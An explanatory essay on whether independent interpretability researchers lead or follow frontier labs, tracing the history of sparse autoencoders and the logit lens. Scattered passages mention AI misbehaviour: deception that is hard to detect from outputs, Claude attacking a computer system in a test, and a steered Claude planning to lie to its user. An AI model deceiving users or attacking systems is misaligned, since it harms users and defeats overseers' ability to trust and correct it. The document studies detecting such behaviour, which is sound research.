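# Does independent interpretability research lead or follow the frontier AI labs?

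## Who counts as independent, and what it would mean to lead

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, and a training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network gives good output. The engineers cannot tell from these numbers why the network gave one answer and not another. Some of the research on this problem takes place inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest takes place in universities, nonprofits, start-ups and people's spare time. Researchers disagree about which side sets the direction, and some of the disagreement is about what "independent" and "lead" mean.

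### What researchers look at inside a model

The numbers that training adjusts are the network's weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. When a user types a question, the network computes its way from the input through a stack of layers. The numbers it produces on the way are its activations, and these differ with every input. A neuron is a single unit with a single activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each word or piece of a word also has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $x_l$ is the stream before layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what that layer computes, then

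$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The stream is a running total, so a researcher can ask what each layer put into it.

A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains directions with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher feeds it many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activations, getting the point (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is the cat direction.

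Early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. They found instead that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which Anthropic's collection of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In a second toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons gain nothing from this because they form only three pairs, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. The scheme only works if few concepts are present at once, because "cat" and "chair" together switch on all three neurons, and so do "cat" and "bread". Researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of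 a few features, to try to separate the overlapping features.

Superposition is a contested hypothesis. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in an essay that most neurons that look mixed are not. He reads one of the field's standard examples, a neuron in an image model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, as responding to pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL, and that he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that explaining some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a full picture. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work solid but the excitement overdone, because the old and new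 percentages are not directly comparable. Whether or not the theory holds, most research inside and outside the labs still uses the vocabulary of features and superposition.

All of this needs access to a model's internals, meaning its weights, activations and gradients (gradients measure how a small change in one number would alter the output). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from two frontier labs and three other organisations, point out that purely behavioural experiments, which need only the model's text, uncovered many of the best-known facts about language models. But behaviour leaves some questions open, such as whether a model plans ahead or only appears to. Deception is especially hard to detect from behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares testing for it from the outside to finding a terrorist by asking people whether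 they are terrorists. He has an interest in the subject, but the logic doesn't depend on who presents it.

Given the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's small model Gemma-2-2B completes the sentence with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues report that both routes exist inside the model. On one, "Texas" features become active and then activate features that promote the word "Austin", while other paths run straight from Dallas to Austin. A researcher can check such an account by changing the Texas activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

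A customer who uses a model through a chat window cannot examine its internals. The labs don't release the weights of their best models, so almost nobody outside their own staff can study the inside of Claude or Gemini. Other researchers depend on open-weight models such as Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the examination of internal parameters among the kinds of research that open models allow and closed ones do not.

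### The groups in the field

The frontier-lab teams are the most visible. Anthropic's team works on the company's own products, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the aim of catching unwanted behaviour in Claude both during training and after release. University groups have studied interpretability for longer. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces focused studies of linguistic structure in neural language models back to 2016. Naomi Saphra was then at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and Sarah Wiegreffe was at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Goodfire is a business that sells interpretability. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord, trained the Pythia models so that outsiders would have something to study, and later acquired paid staff. Some people work without any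 institution, such as the blogger known only as nostalgebraist, who in 2020 published the logit lens, a way of reading a middle layer's activation as words.

Mentoring programmes sit between these groups. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with established researchers, some of whom work at frontier labs. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people from outside the company to do research under Anthropic staff.

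"Independent" can therefore mean several things. Unaffiliated research, the narrowest category, is work by individuals or volunteer groups with no employer or supervisor at a frontier lab. Outside research is much broader and includes work by anyone a frontier lab doesn't employ, such as professors and start-up founders. Lab-mentored research is work by people outside a lab's staff that a lab employee supervises or a lab pays for. Research by a MATS scholar with a mentor at Google DeepMind is both outside and lab-mentored. nostalgebraist's post is unaffiliated under any interpretation.

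The answer can depend on how "independent" is defined, as one author list shows. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders, and trained more than 200 autoencoders to test it. Of the paper's fifteen authors, four are listed as "Independent", three belong to Decode Research, and one each belongs to University College London, the firm Cambridge Consultants, MATS and Anthropic. The other four list no affiliation.

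The paper is unaffiliated work if judged by its two lead authors, both listed as "Independent". It is also outside work by headcount, since ten of the fifteen authors place themselves outside the frontier labs. But three of the four authors without an affiliation (Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda) were also among the eight Google DeepMind researchers who signed a statement of their team's plans that December, Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to the contribution statement, Nanda and Samuel Marks, the Anthropic author, supervised the project and helped design the evaluation suite, which makes it lab-mentored. Judged by its funding, the project is outside work again, since it came out of MATS, with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and computing time from the cloud company Lambda. Someone could therefore cite the paper in good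 faith as evidence either that independents produce the field's benchmarks or that supposedly independent work depends on the labs.

People and companies can also move between independent and lab research. Cammarata did his earlier neuron work at OpenAI and his later work at Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has since held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, his next essay would count as lab research, even if it were about the same neurons.

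Whether the labs lead also depends on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term, and he and his colleagues at OpenAI first used it publicly in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses it has since taken on. The strict technical sense covers only work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, while the looser technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The term can also mean the work of one particular community, which grew up around AI-safety forums, or simply all interpretability research. If only that community's work counts, the field starts inside a lab, and the labs have led from the start by definition. The looser technical sense allows a fairer comparison because it includes the university work of the 2010s and leaves the question open.

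### Four tests of leading

Priority means publishing an idea first, and who has it depends on how the idea is worded. Any of three groups could have priority on superposition, depending on what the term means. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that Arora and colleagues described the basic idea in 2016, and that its mathematics goes back further, to work on compressed sensing (the recovery of a signal from few measurements). The hypothesis that superposition explains unreadable neurons came from early work on vision models. By his account, Anthropic's team then recognized that the problem was central to language models and much worse there, and gave a theoretical basis for believing so.

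Uptake means that the other side used the idea and said so. Requiring acknowledgement makes the test checkable, but the test then misses silent borrowing and repeats any mistakes in the credits. For example, activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes, is now a standard tool. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field attributed it to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe find two groups applying it to neural networks in 2020. A citation alone is weak evidence of uptake, since researchers cite a lot of work that they never use.

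A change of direction is a stronger result, in which the other side changes its later research programme because of the idea. This is hard to establish, since a lab may drop a line of work soon after an outsider criticises it and still have its own reasons. The reasons Lindsey gives for the Anthropic team's move towards present-day safety work include newer models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and recent incidents in which Claude misbehaved. A stated reason is better evidence than a coincidence of dates, though teams do not always know or say why they changed direction.

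The fourth test, counterfactual effect, is whether the other side would have reached the same result anyway, and how much later. If a lab reached a result in June with an outsider's help and would otherwise have reached it in December, the effect is six months. Nobody can observe the alternative date, so the estimate rests on indirect signs, above all whether others were already close. If two groups reach a result separately within weeks of each other, that is good evidence that neither made much difference to the date.

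A hypothetical case shows how research can pass some tests of leadership and fail others. A doctoral student works out how to find the layer at which a model determines whom a pronoun refers to, and posts the method on her blog in March. A team at a frontier lab, which has been working on the same idea since January, never sees the post and publishes the method in September, tested on the lab's own model. The student has priority by six months, but she did not lead the team. There was no uptake, because the team did not use her work. Her post did not change the team's plans for the following year, and without it the September paper would have come out on the same day with the same contents. Suppose instead that the team reads her post in April, credits it, and saves two months of failed attempts. Her work then has uptake and a counterfactual effect of two months, but it still has not changed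 the direction of the lab's programme.

The tests apply equally to labs. A lab paper that outsiders never build on has not led them, however large the model in it.

### Repeating, extending, spreading, and working apart

Much research falls somewhere between a new idea and a mere copy. A replication repeats another group's experiment, on the same model or a comparable one, to see whether the result holds. An extension applies an existing method to a new question, model or scale, or changes the method. Popularisation makes an idea easier to find or use, through a tutorial, a software library or a catchy name, without adding a new result.

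Work on attribution graphs includes replication, extension and popularisation. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. Anthropic published the method with examples from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues describe replications by several groups, which rebuilt the method on small open models and recovered many of the original findings. Hanna and Mueller extended the work to a new question, how a small Llama model reads ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and found features that track where a clause ends. The two-part video series *Attribution Graphs for Dummies* popularises the method.

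Someone who replicates a result isn't first, but can still lead by another test. A failed replication may make the original team change its plans, and a software library can save other people months of work. A lab can also popularise an idea that outside researchers were already exploring. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had long been interested in sparse encoding before promising results from Anthropic in 2023 set off a rush of work on sparse autoencoders.

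Two groups can also reach an idea separately, or work with little knowledge of each other, so that neither leads nor follows. Amodei says that his company discovered the usefulness of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others". For years, interpretability also had two communities that worked apart. Researchers in natural-language processing published at their own conferences and had a dedicated workshop from 2018. The mechanistic community, until mid-2023, mostly shared its findings on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Many of the language researchers did not know that the mechanistic community existed. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts that when the two met, the language researchers complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" established methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations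 went deeper.

This split differs from the one between labs and outsiders. The mechanistic community included students, hobbyists and volunteers as well as Anthropic staff, and Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how their lead authors entered the field, not by employer. An unaffiliated blogger in 2021 may have been closer to Anthropic's thinking than to a professor's.

### Two opposing views

On one view, outsiders mostly repeat lab results on small open models. Saphra and Wiegreffe, themselves outsiders, lend this some support. They observe that Anthropic's work often becomes the focus of the mechanistic community, and they list many papers that followed its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders. (OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote some of those papers, so labs follow one another too.) Scale also supports this view, since Lindsey and colleagues concede that the behaviours and mechanisms in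 the small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Even when outsiders find something new, they may be unable to tell how widely it applies. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's recent neuron studies but regrets that nobody outside can know whether the techniques work on lab models with unpublished designs, though he expects some of the work to transfer. Some of the most pressing questions also now arise inside the labs. If Claude attacks a real computer system during a test, only people with access to Claude's activations can examine what was happening inside it.

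On the opposing view, several of the field's standard methods began outside the labs. Language researchers were training probes, simple classifiers that test whether a layer's activations encode a given fact, well before Anthropic existed. The logit lens came from a blogger, and the work on superposition had a forerunner in 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe go further and say that current researchers often reinvent the methods of the earlier academic field and rediscover its findings. Small models are also less of a handicap on this view, because researchers can show that a method works on a small model and then apply it to a large one. Amodei, who runs a frontier lab, calls interpretability a natural fit for academic and independent researchers, since much of it does not need huge computing resources.

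Those who emphasize the labs' role can accept that outsiders published first in every case they list, and still argue that an idea nobody used until a lab took it up shows little more than priority. Those who emphasize outsiders can accept that labs choose the fashionable topics, and still argue that work on those topics need not be repetition. The charge of rediscovery is also weaker evidence against the labs than it seems, because it has been made against outside researchers too. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov complained that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had ignored some five years of earlier research. Neither Zou nor Hendrycks worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

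## Sparse autoencoders: a case history

Sparse autoencoders are a fair test of these two views because people inside and outside Anthropic worked on them during the same year, published within weeks of each other, and gave accounts of where the idea came from. Their accounts agree on most points but not all.

### From vision research to a start-up's report

A sparse autoencoder is a form of dictionary learning that needs relatively little compute. Dictionary learning, which is much older than language models, starts with a large set of vectors and looks for a list of directions, called the dictionary, so that a weighted sum of a few directions approximates each vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used it in the 1990s to model the brain's neurons as the few factors that make up a natural image.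 Language researchers later tried it on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and at least one group used a sparse autoencoder to do so.

In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes their dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than the stream has dimensions. A dictionary of that size cannot represent the extra features that superposition predicts.

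Interest in those extra features grew after September 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks and showed that superposition can arise in ordinary training if each feature is rarely active. They listed three ways to deal with it: building models without superposition, using dictionary learning to recover the features of a finished model, or combining the two.

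Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the start-up Conjecture, took up dictionary learning within months. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* cites Anthropic's recent results as its motivation. The report probably came out around the end of 2022, since their follow-up slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, date the newer work mainly to January and February 2023.

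Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check whether a method has found them. The Conjecture team therefore generated artificial activations. They drew random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, to serve as the true features. They made each data point by adding up a few of these features, with some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. Then they trained an autoencoder on the sums alone. To score it, they found the learned direction closest to each true feature and averaged the similarities, so a score of 1 meant perfect recovery.

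The team had half expected the autoencoder to rebuild the toy data well while missing the true directions, but it recovered nearly all of them. The sparsity setting worked across an almost tenfold range, and a dictionary up to eight times too large still worked. Results from a small six-layer language model looked different enough from the toy results to need more experiments, but the team published anyway so that others could start. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (Sharkey, 2023), which shared slides on 30 April, reported better results. On a tiny model with a residual stream of only 16 numbers, the results now resembled those on the toy data, and the team suspected that it had undertrained the earlier autoencoders. One of the new features responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

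Conjecture's code was proprietary. Volunteers rebuilt the toy experiment and published their own code so that others could test and extend it. Bricken and colleagues credit Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben with partially replicating Conjecture's work. All three then co-wrote the main outside paper, which lists Riggs Smith as Logan Riggs.

### Anthropic's route to the same tool

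Anthropic's team spent the months after *Toy Models* working on all three approaches the paper had proposed. They had considered models without superposition the cleanest solution, but gave up on them after an experiment of their own. Brian Chen trained models in which neurons usually fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

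A small calculation by the team explains why. Suppose that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and that it meets four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

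If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The mixed neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it.

That left dictionary learning on finished models. The team tried several of the classic algorithms but settled on sparse autoencoders, partly because autoencoders can handle very large datasets. The classic algorithms may also be too powerful, since they could recover features that the model itself has no way to read. In *Dictionary Learning Worries*, part of a May 2023 team update, Henighan and Olah called dictionary learning their top contender. They wrote that their concerns about its full-blown form pointed towards "the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al.", though they also had a reservation about sparse autoencoders.

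### How the method works

Let $x$ be the activations at one place in a model, a vector of $d$ numbers. The autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder has one row of weights for each feature. It takes the dot product of each row with $x$, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU). The output $c$ is a long list of feature values, most of them zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

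Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of activation vectors to make this quantity small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature values, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. A dictionary with more directions than $x$ has numbers could usually reconstruct $x$ in infinitely many ways, and the second term pushes the autoencoder towards those that use few features. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one.

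For a small example, take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions, $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (0.6, 0.8)$. Some input produces the activation $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. Two descriptions fit exactly:

$$x = 1.2A + 1.6B \qquad \text{and} \qquad x = 2C$$

Neither description has any reconstruction error. The feature values add up to 2.8 for $A$ and $B$ and to 2 for $C$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the losses are 0.28 and 0.20, so training favours $C$ alone.

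The encoder still has to arrive at that answer, and here the two groups differed. The outside team used the same weights in both parts, an arrangement known as tied weights:

$$\hat{x} = W^{T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Each row of $W$ is a feature's direction, and it also serves as the feature's detector. Anthropic gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, $W_e$ and $W_d$, and subtracted a shared bias $b_d$ before encoding, to add it back at the end:

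$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

In the example, tied weights without biases give $A$ a value of 1.2, $B$ a value of 1.6 and $C$ a value of 2 for the input $(1.2, 1.6)$. Because all three features are on, the reconstruction is $(2.4, 3.2)$, twice what it should be. A bias of $-1.2$ would turn $A$ off for this input, but it would also weaken $A$ when $A$ is present, giving 0.8 instead of 2 for the input $(2, 0)$. With separate weights, $A$'s detector can be $(1, -0.75)$ while its direction stays $(1, 0)$. The detector gives exactly 0 for $(1.2, 1.6)$ and 2 for $(2, 0)$. $C$ still responds somewhat to a pure $A$, so the biases are still needed.

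Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in their trained autoencoders. Three features for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, had similar directions, but the directions used to detect them were further apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it, and because tying halves the memory needed. Tying did no harm on the residual stream, but on neuron activations they kept more working features when they separated the weights. The two groups' results therefore agree more than their equations suggest.

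### The two papers of autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023. The first three authors were at EleutherAI, which was founded by volunteers, and the last author, Sharkey, had by then moved to Apollo Research. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing time through EleutherAI, and charitable funders provided the money. No author worked at a frontier lab. Bricken and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published theirs on 4 October.

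| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained for the study |
| Place in the model | Mainly the residual stream | The neurons |
| Activation vectors used for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Features in the dictionary | Half to eight times the width of the stream; 1,024 in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072; closest study of 4,096 |
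| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Separate |
| Main checks | Explanations by GPT-4, edits to features in a set task, case studies | Human ratings, explanations by Claude, removing and forcing features, comparison with a second model |

Both groups used text from the Pile, a large public collection. The outsiders studied small, ordinary language models, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Anthropic studied about the simplest model that contains neurons, but trained on at least 160 times as much data and found that more data made the features sharper.

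Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability with a procedure developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five pieces of text, with a feature's activation marked at every word, and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other pieces. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, the autoencoder's features scored higher than random directions, the stream's own coordinates, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The lead was clear in the early layers, but by layer 4 the lead over independent component analysis was about zero, and in the last layer the autoencoder's lead was minimal. Some individual features scored poorly, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

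Their other main test was causal. The team gave a model the prompt "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They then used activation patching, which here meant copying some feature values into this run from a run with Vanessa in place of Bob. They needed to copy fewer features than principal components to bring the model's output equally close to its output in the Vanessa run. This is better evidence than the scores, because an explanation can fit a feature that the model never uses.

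The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, rose from 25 to 40. In autoencoders trained on neuron activations, many features never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which left fewer features to score than there were neurons.

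In Anthropic's tests, features were easier to interpret than individual neurons. One researcher rated both from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it stood for. When Claude was given explanations of features and asked which words they made more likely, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

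An autoencoder might find patterns in the text rather than in the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this in two ways. They shuffled the model's weights at random and trained the autoencoder again, and got many features for single words and others that made little sense. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. A typical feature's activations correlated at 0.72 with those of its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They could not settle how much of the model the features explain. Replacing the neurons with the 4,096-feature reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%, but the team warned against relying on these figures because each further gain may need ever more features.

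Larger dictionaries also split features. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three was mostly for letters and another was for digits. The third puzzled the team until they found that it fires on base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

Each paper contributes something the other lacks. Anthropic's is a much more thorough study of what a feature is, but it examines a one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to deeper ones. They take reassurance from the outside researchers, who had already found interpretable features in models with several layers.

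### Replication, and the move to Claude

Anthropic showed its results to several outside researchers before publication and included their comments with the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, had trained a sparse autoencoder on a different, open one-layer model and replicated the core results. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and rough training code. This release was a modest forerunner of collections such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

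Nanda also found things that the paper had not reported. He was surprised that 92% of his features were dense across the neurons, meaning that not even ten neurons could account for one of them. More than half of the features hardly ever fired, and nearly all of these had the same detector, so much so that 95% of them fired on one input. The shared detector appeared again when he trained from a different random start, and he could not work out what it meant. When he forced the autoencoder away from it, another such cluster formed. He agreed with Anthropic about tied weights, since the typical feature's detector and direction had a similarity of only 0.5 in his autoencoder, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

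Whether any of this would work on a large model was still open. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling. They trained three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active at a time on average, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The loss had changed a little:

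$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\|W_{d,i}\|_2$$

The penalty now multiplies each feature's value by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, an autoencoder whose directions can have any length could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The features were far more abstract than those of 2023. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder's training data contained no images. Others responded to security flaws in code, flattery and secrecy. The team could also force a feature to several times its normal maximum. Claude wrote a program with a memory bug that it otherwise avoided when they did this with the feature for unsafe code, and it planned to lie to the user when they did it with the feature for secrecy. The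 researchers cautioned that a model can have a feature for lying without being dishonest.

The team also acknowledged that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. They thought they might have found only a small fraction of Sonnet's features, and that finding all of them with current methods would take more computation than training Sonnet had. Outsiders could not have done this study without Claude's weights, and they can't fully check it either. The paper omits the model's size and the units on some of its graphs.

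The 2023 Anthropic paper studied neurons, but the 2024 paper moved to the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues had done most of their work outside the company. Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for the move. The stream is narrower, so working on it takes less compute, and it adds up features that a model has spread over several layers. But according to the paper's list of contributions, Hoagy Cunningham, who had joined Anthropic in the meantime, ran the early tests that made the move look safe.

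### What the two sides wrote about each other

Cunningham and colleagues, the outside team, write that they build on a report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, which motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues start earlier, with *Toy Models*. They say that it proposed dictionary learning and that this prompted outsiders to investigate sparse autoencoders independently, in parallel with Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, because Conjecture was itself responding to *Toy Models*, but each group starts its account with work from its own side.

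Anthropic's paper nevertheless says that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders at a time when Anthropic was exploring them as one approach among several. It also wrongly describes Conjecture's language model as having one layer, where the report describes six. Anthropic has been less careful when writing for the public. Its *Interpretability info sheet* says that its team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning to see inside AI models. Judging by Anthropic's own papers, that claim is too strong. The team can claim to have proposed dictionary learning as a remedy for superposition and to have applied it to a commercial model.

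A member of the outside team later compared the two papers point by point. He thought both groups had followed Conjecture's lead, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He also believed each group had been pleasantly surprised to learn of the other, and he counted their agreement as a form of replication. The two groups were in touch by the time of publication. Anthropic thanked Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Huben and Aidan Ewart for comments on its paper, and the outside team thanked Adam Jermyn of Anthropic in theirs.

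The most direct link between Conjecture and Anthropic is Trenton Bricken. Conjecture thanked him in its report for comments. According to Anthropic's paper, he was the first to implement sparse autoencoders there, and he argued for them. The volunteers who rebuilt Conjecture's toy experiment mention that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, had also replicated it. So the person who brought the method to Anthropic had read Conjecture's report closely enough to repeat its main experiment.

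He may have had another source, however. *Trenton Bricken CV* lists him at Berkeley's Redwood institute for theoretical neuroscience from September 2022 and at Anthropic from January 2023. The people he worked with at Redwood included Olshausen, who had helped to invent dictionary learning and had co-written the 2021 paper on transformers. If Conjecture's report came out in December, Bricken commented on it while he was a visitor in Olshausen's research group, before he joined Anthropic.

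### Who led whom

Different groups were first at different steps. Yun and his co-authors were the first to apply dictionary learning to a transformer, and Anthropic was the first to propose it as a way to resolve superposition. Conjecture was the first to show that a plain sparse autoencoder can recover features from superposition, at least in synthetic data. Cunningham's team published a full paper on language models a few weeks before Anthropic did, though a margin that small matters little. Anthropic published the first results on a commercial model. On balance, outsiders published the method first, in response to a problem that a lab had posed.

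The labs' and outsiders' use of each other's work is unusually well documented, and it went in both directions. Conjecture credits Anthropic with motivating its work, and the outside team relied on OpenAI's scoring procedure and models. Anthropic credits Conjecture with the focus on autoencoders and the volunteers with evidence from deeper networks. Anthropic's paper cites these outsiders for the method, which is evidence against the view that outsiders only repeat what labs have done.

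The evidence that Anthropic changed the outsiders' direction is stronger than the evidence that they changed Anthropic's. *Toy Models* plainly set the agenda for Conjecture and, through Conjecture, for the volunteers. Anthropic was already considering dictionary learning among several options, and it dropped its preferred alternative because of Chen's experiments, not because of anything published elsewhere. Conjecture may have helped to make dictionary learning Anthropic's main approach. Henighan and Olah's note is consistent with that, but Anthropic's team may also have reached the same view independently and cited the nearest published example.

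The counterfactual effect is the hardest of the four to judge. Cunningham's team and Anthropic published only weeks apart, so they probably did not change each other's timetable much. Conjecture's report could have brought both papers forward, since both groups had read it. Without the report, Anthropic would probably still have arrived at sparse autoencoders, perhaps a few months later or with no delay, given the list in *Toy Models* and a new employee who had just come from Olshausen's group. Without *Toy Models*, the outsiders might have taken much longer, since the 2021 paper had been available for more than a year without prompting a comparable effort.

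Dates from inside Anthropic could narrow this down. The paper mentions that Bricken and six colleagues ran early experiments with sparse autoencoders on toy problems, but does not say when. If some of those experiments came before Conjecture's report, Anthropic was already working on the method, and the report mainly influenced the volunteers.

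## Methods that began outside the labs

Sparse autoencoders addressed a problem that Anthropic had posed, but no lab prompted the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist described it as an observation from working with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with public weights, and had not seen anyone else make it. Six years later Anthropic published a refined version and used it on Claude. Three other methods have moved from outside researchers into Anthropic's work, although lab employees worked on some of them from the start.

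### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and its residual stream holds 1,600 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. nostalgebraist applied the same final step to the stream after earlier layers, skipping the remaining layers.

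The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, and then better guesses. In a test text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the top guess for completing "an aut" was "autoreceptor" in earlier layers and "autoregressive", the correct word, in later ones. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million", but the abstract has "billion".

nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately, because after one layer the stream already looked more like the final output than like the input. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested also measuring how far each layer was from the input. The new plots showed a much smaller jump. They also showed that the model kept some words available, such as a rare "plasma" that it would have to repeat later. nostalgebraist added these results to the post.

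The method works because each layer only adds to the stream, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next, though this isn't guaranteed. The post describes an imaginary network that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its activations at every layer. The rotations would lose no information, but applying the final step to the middle layers would produce meaningless output.

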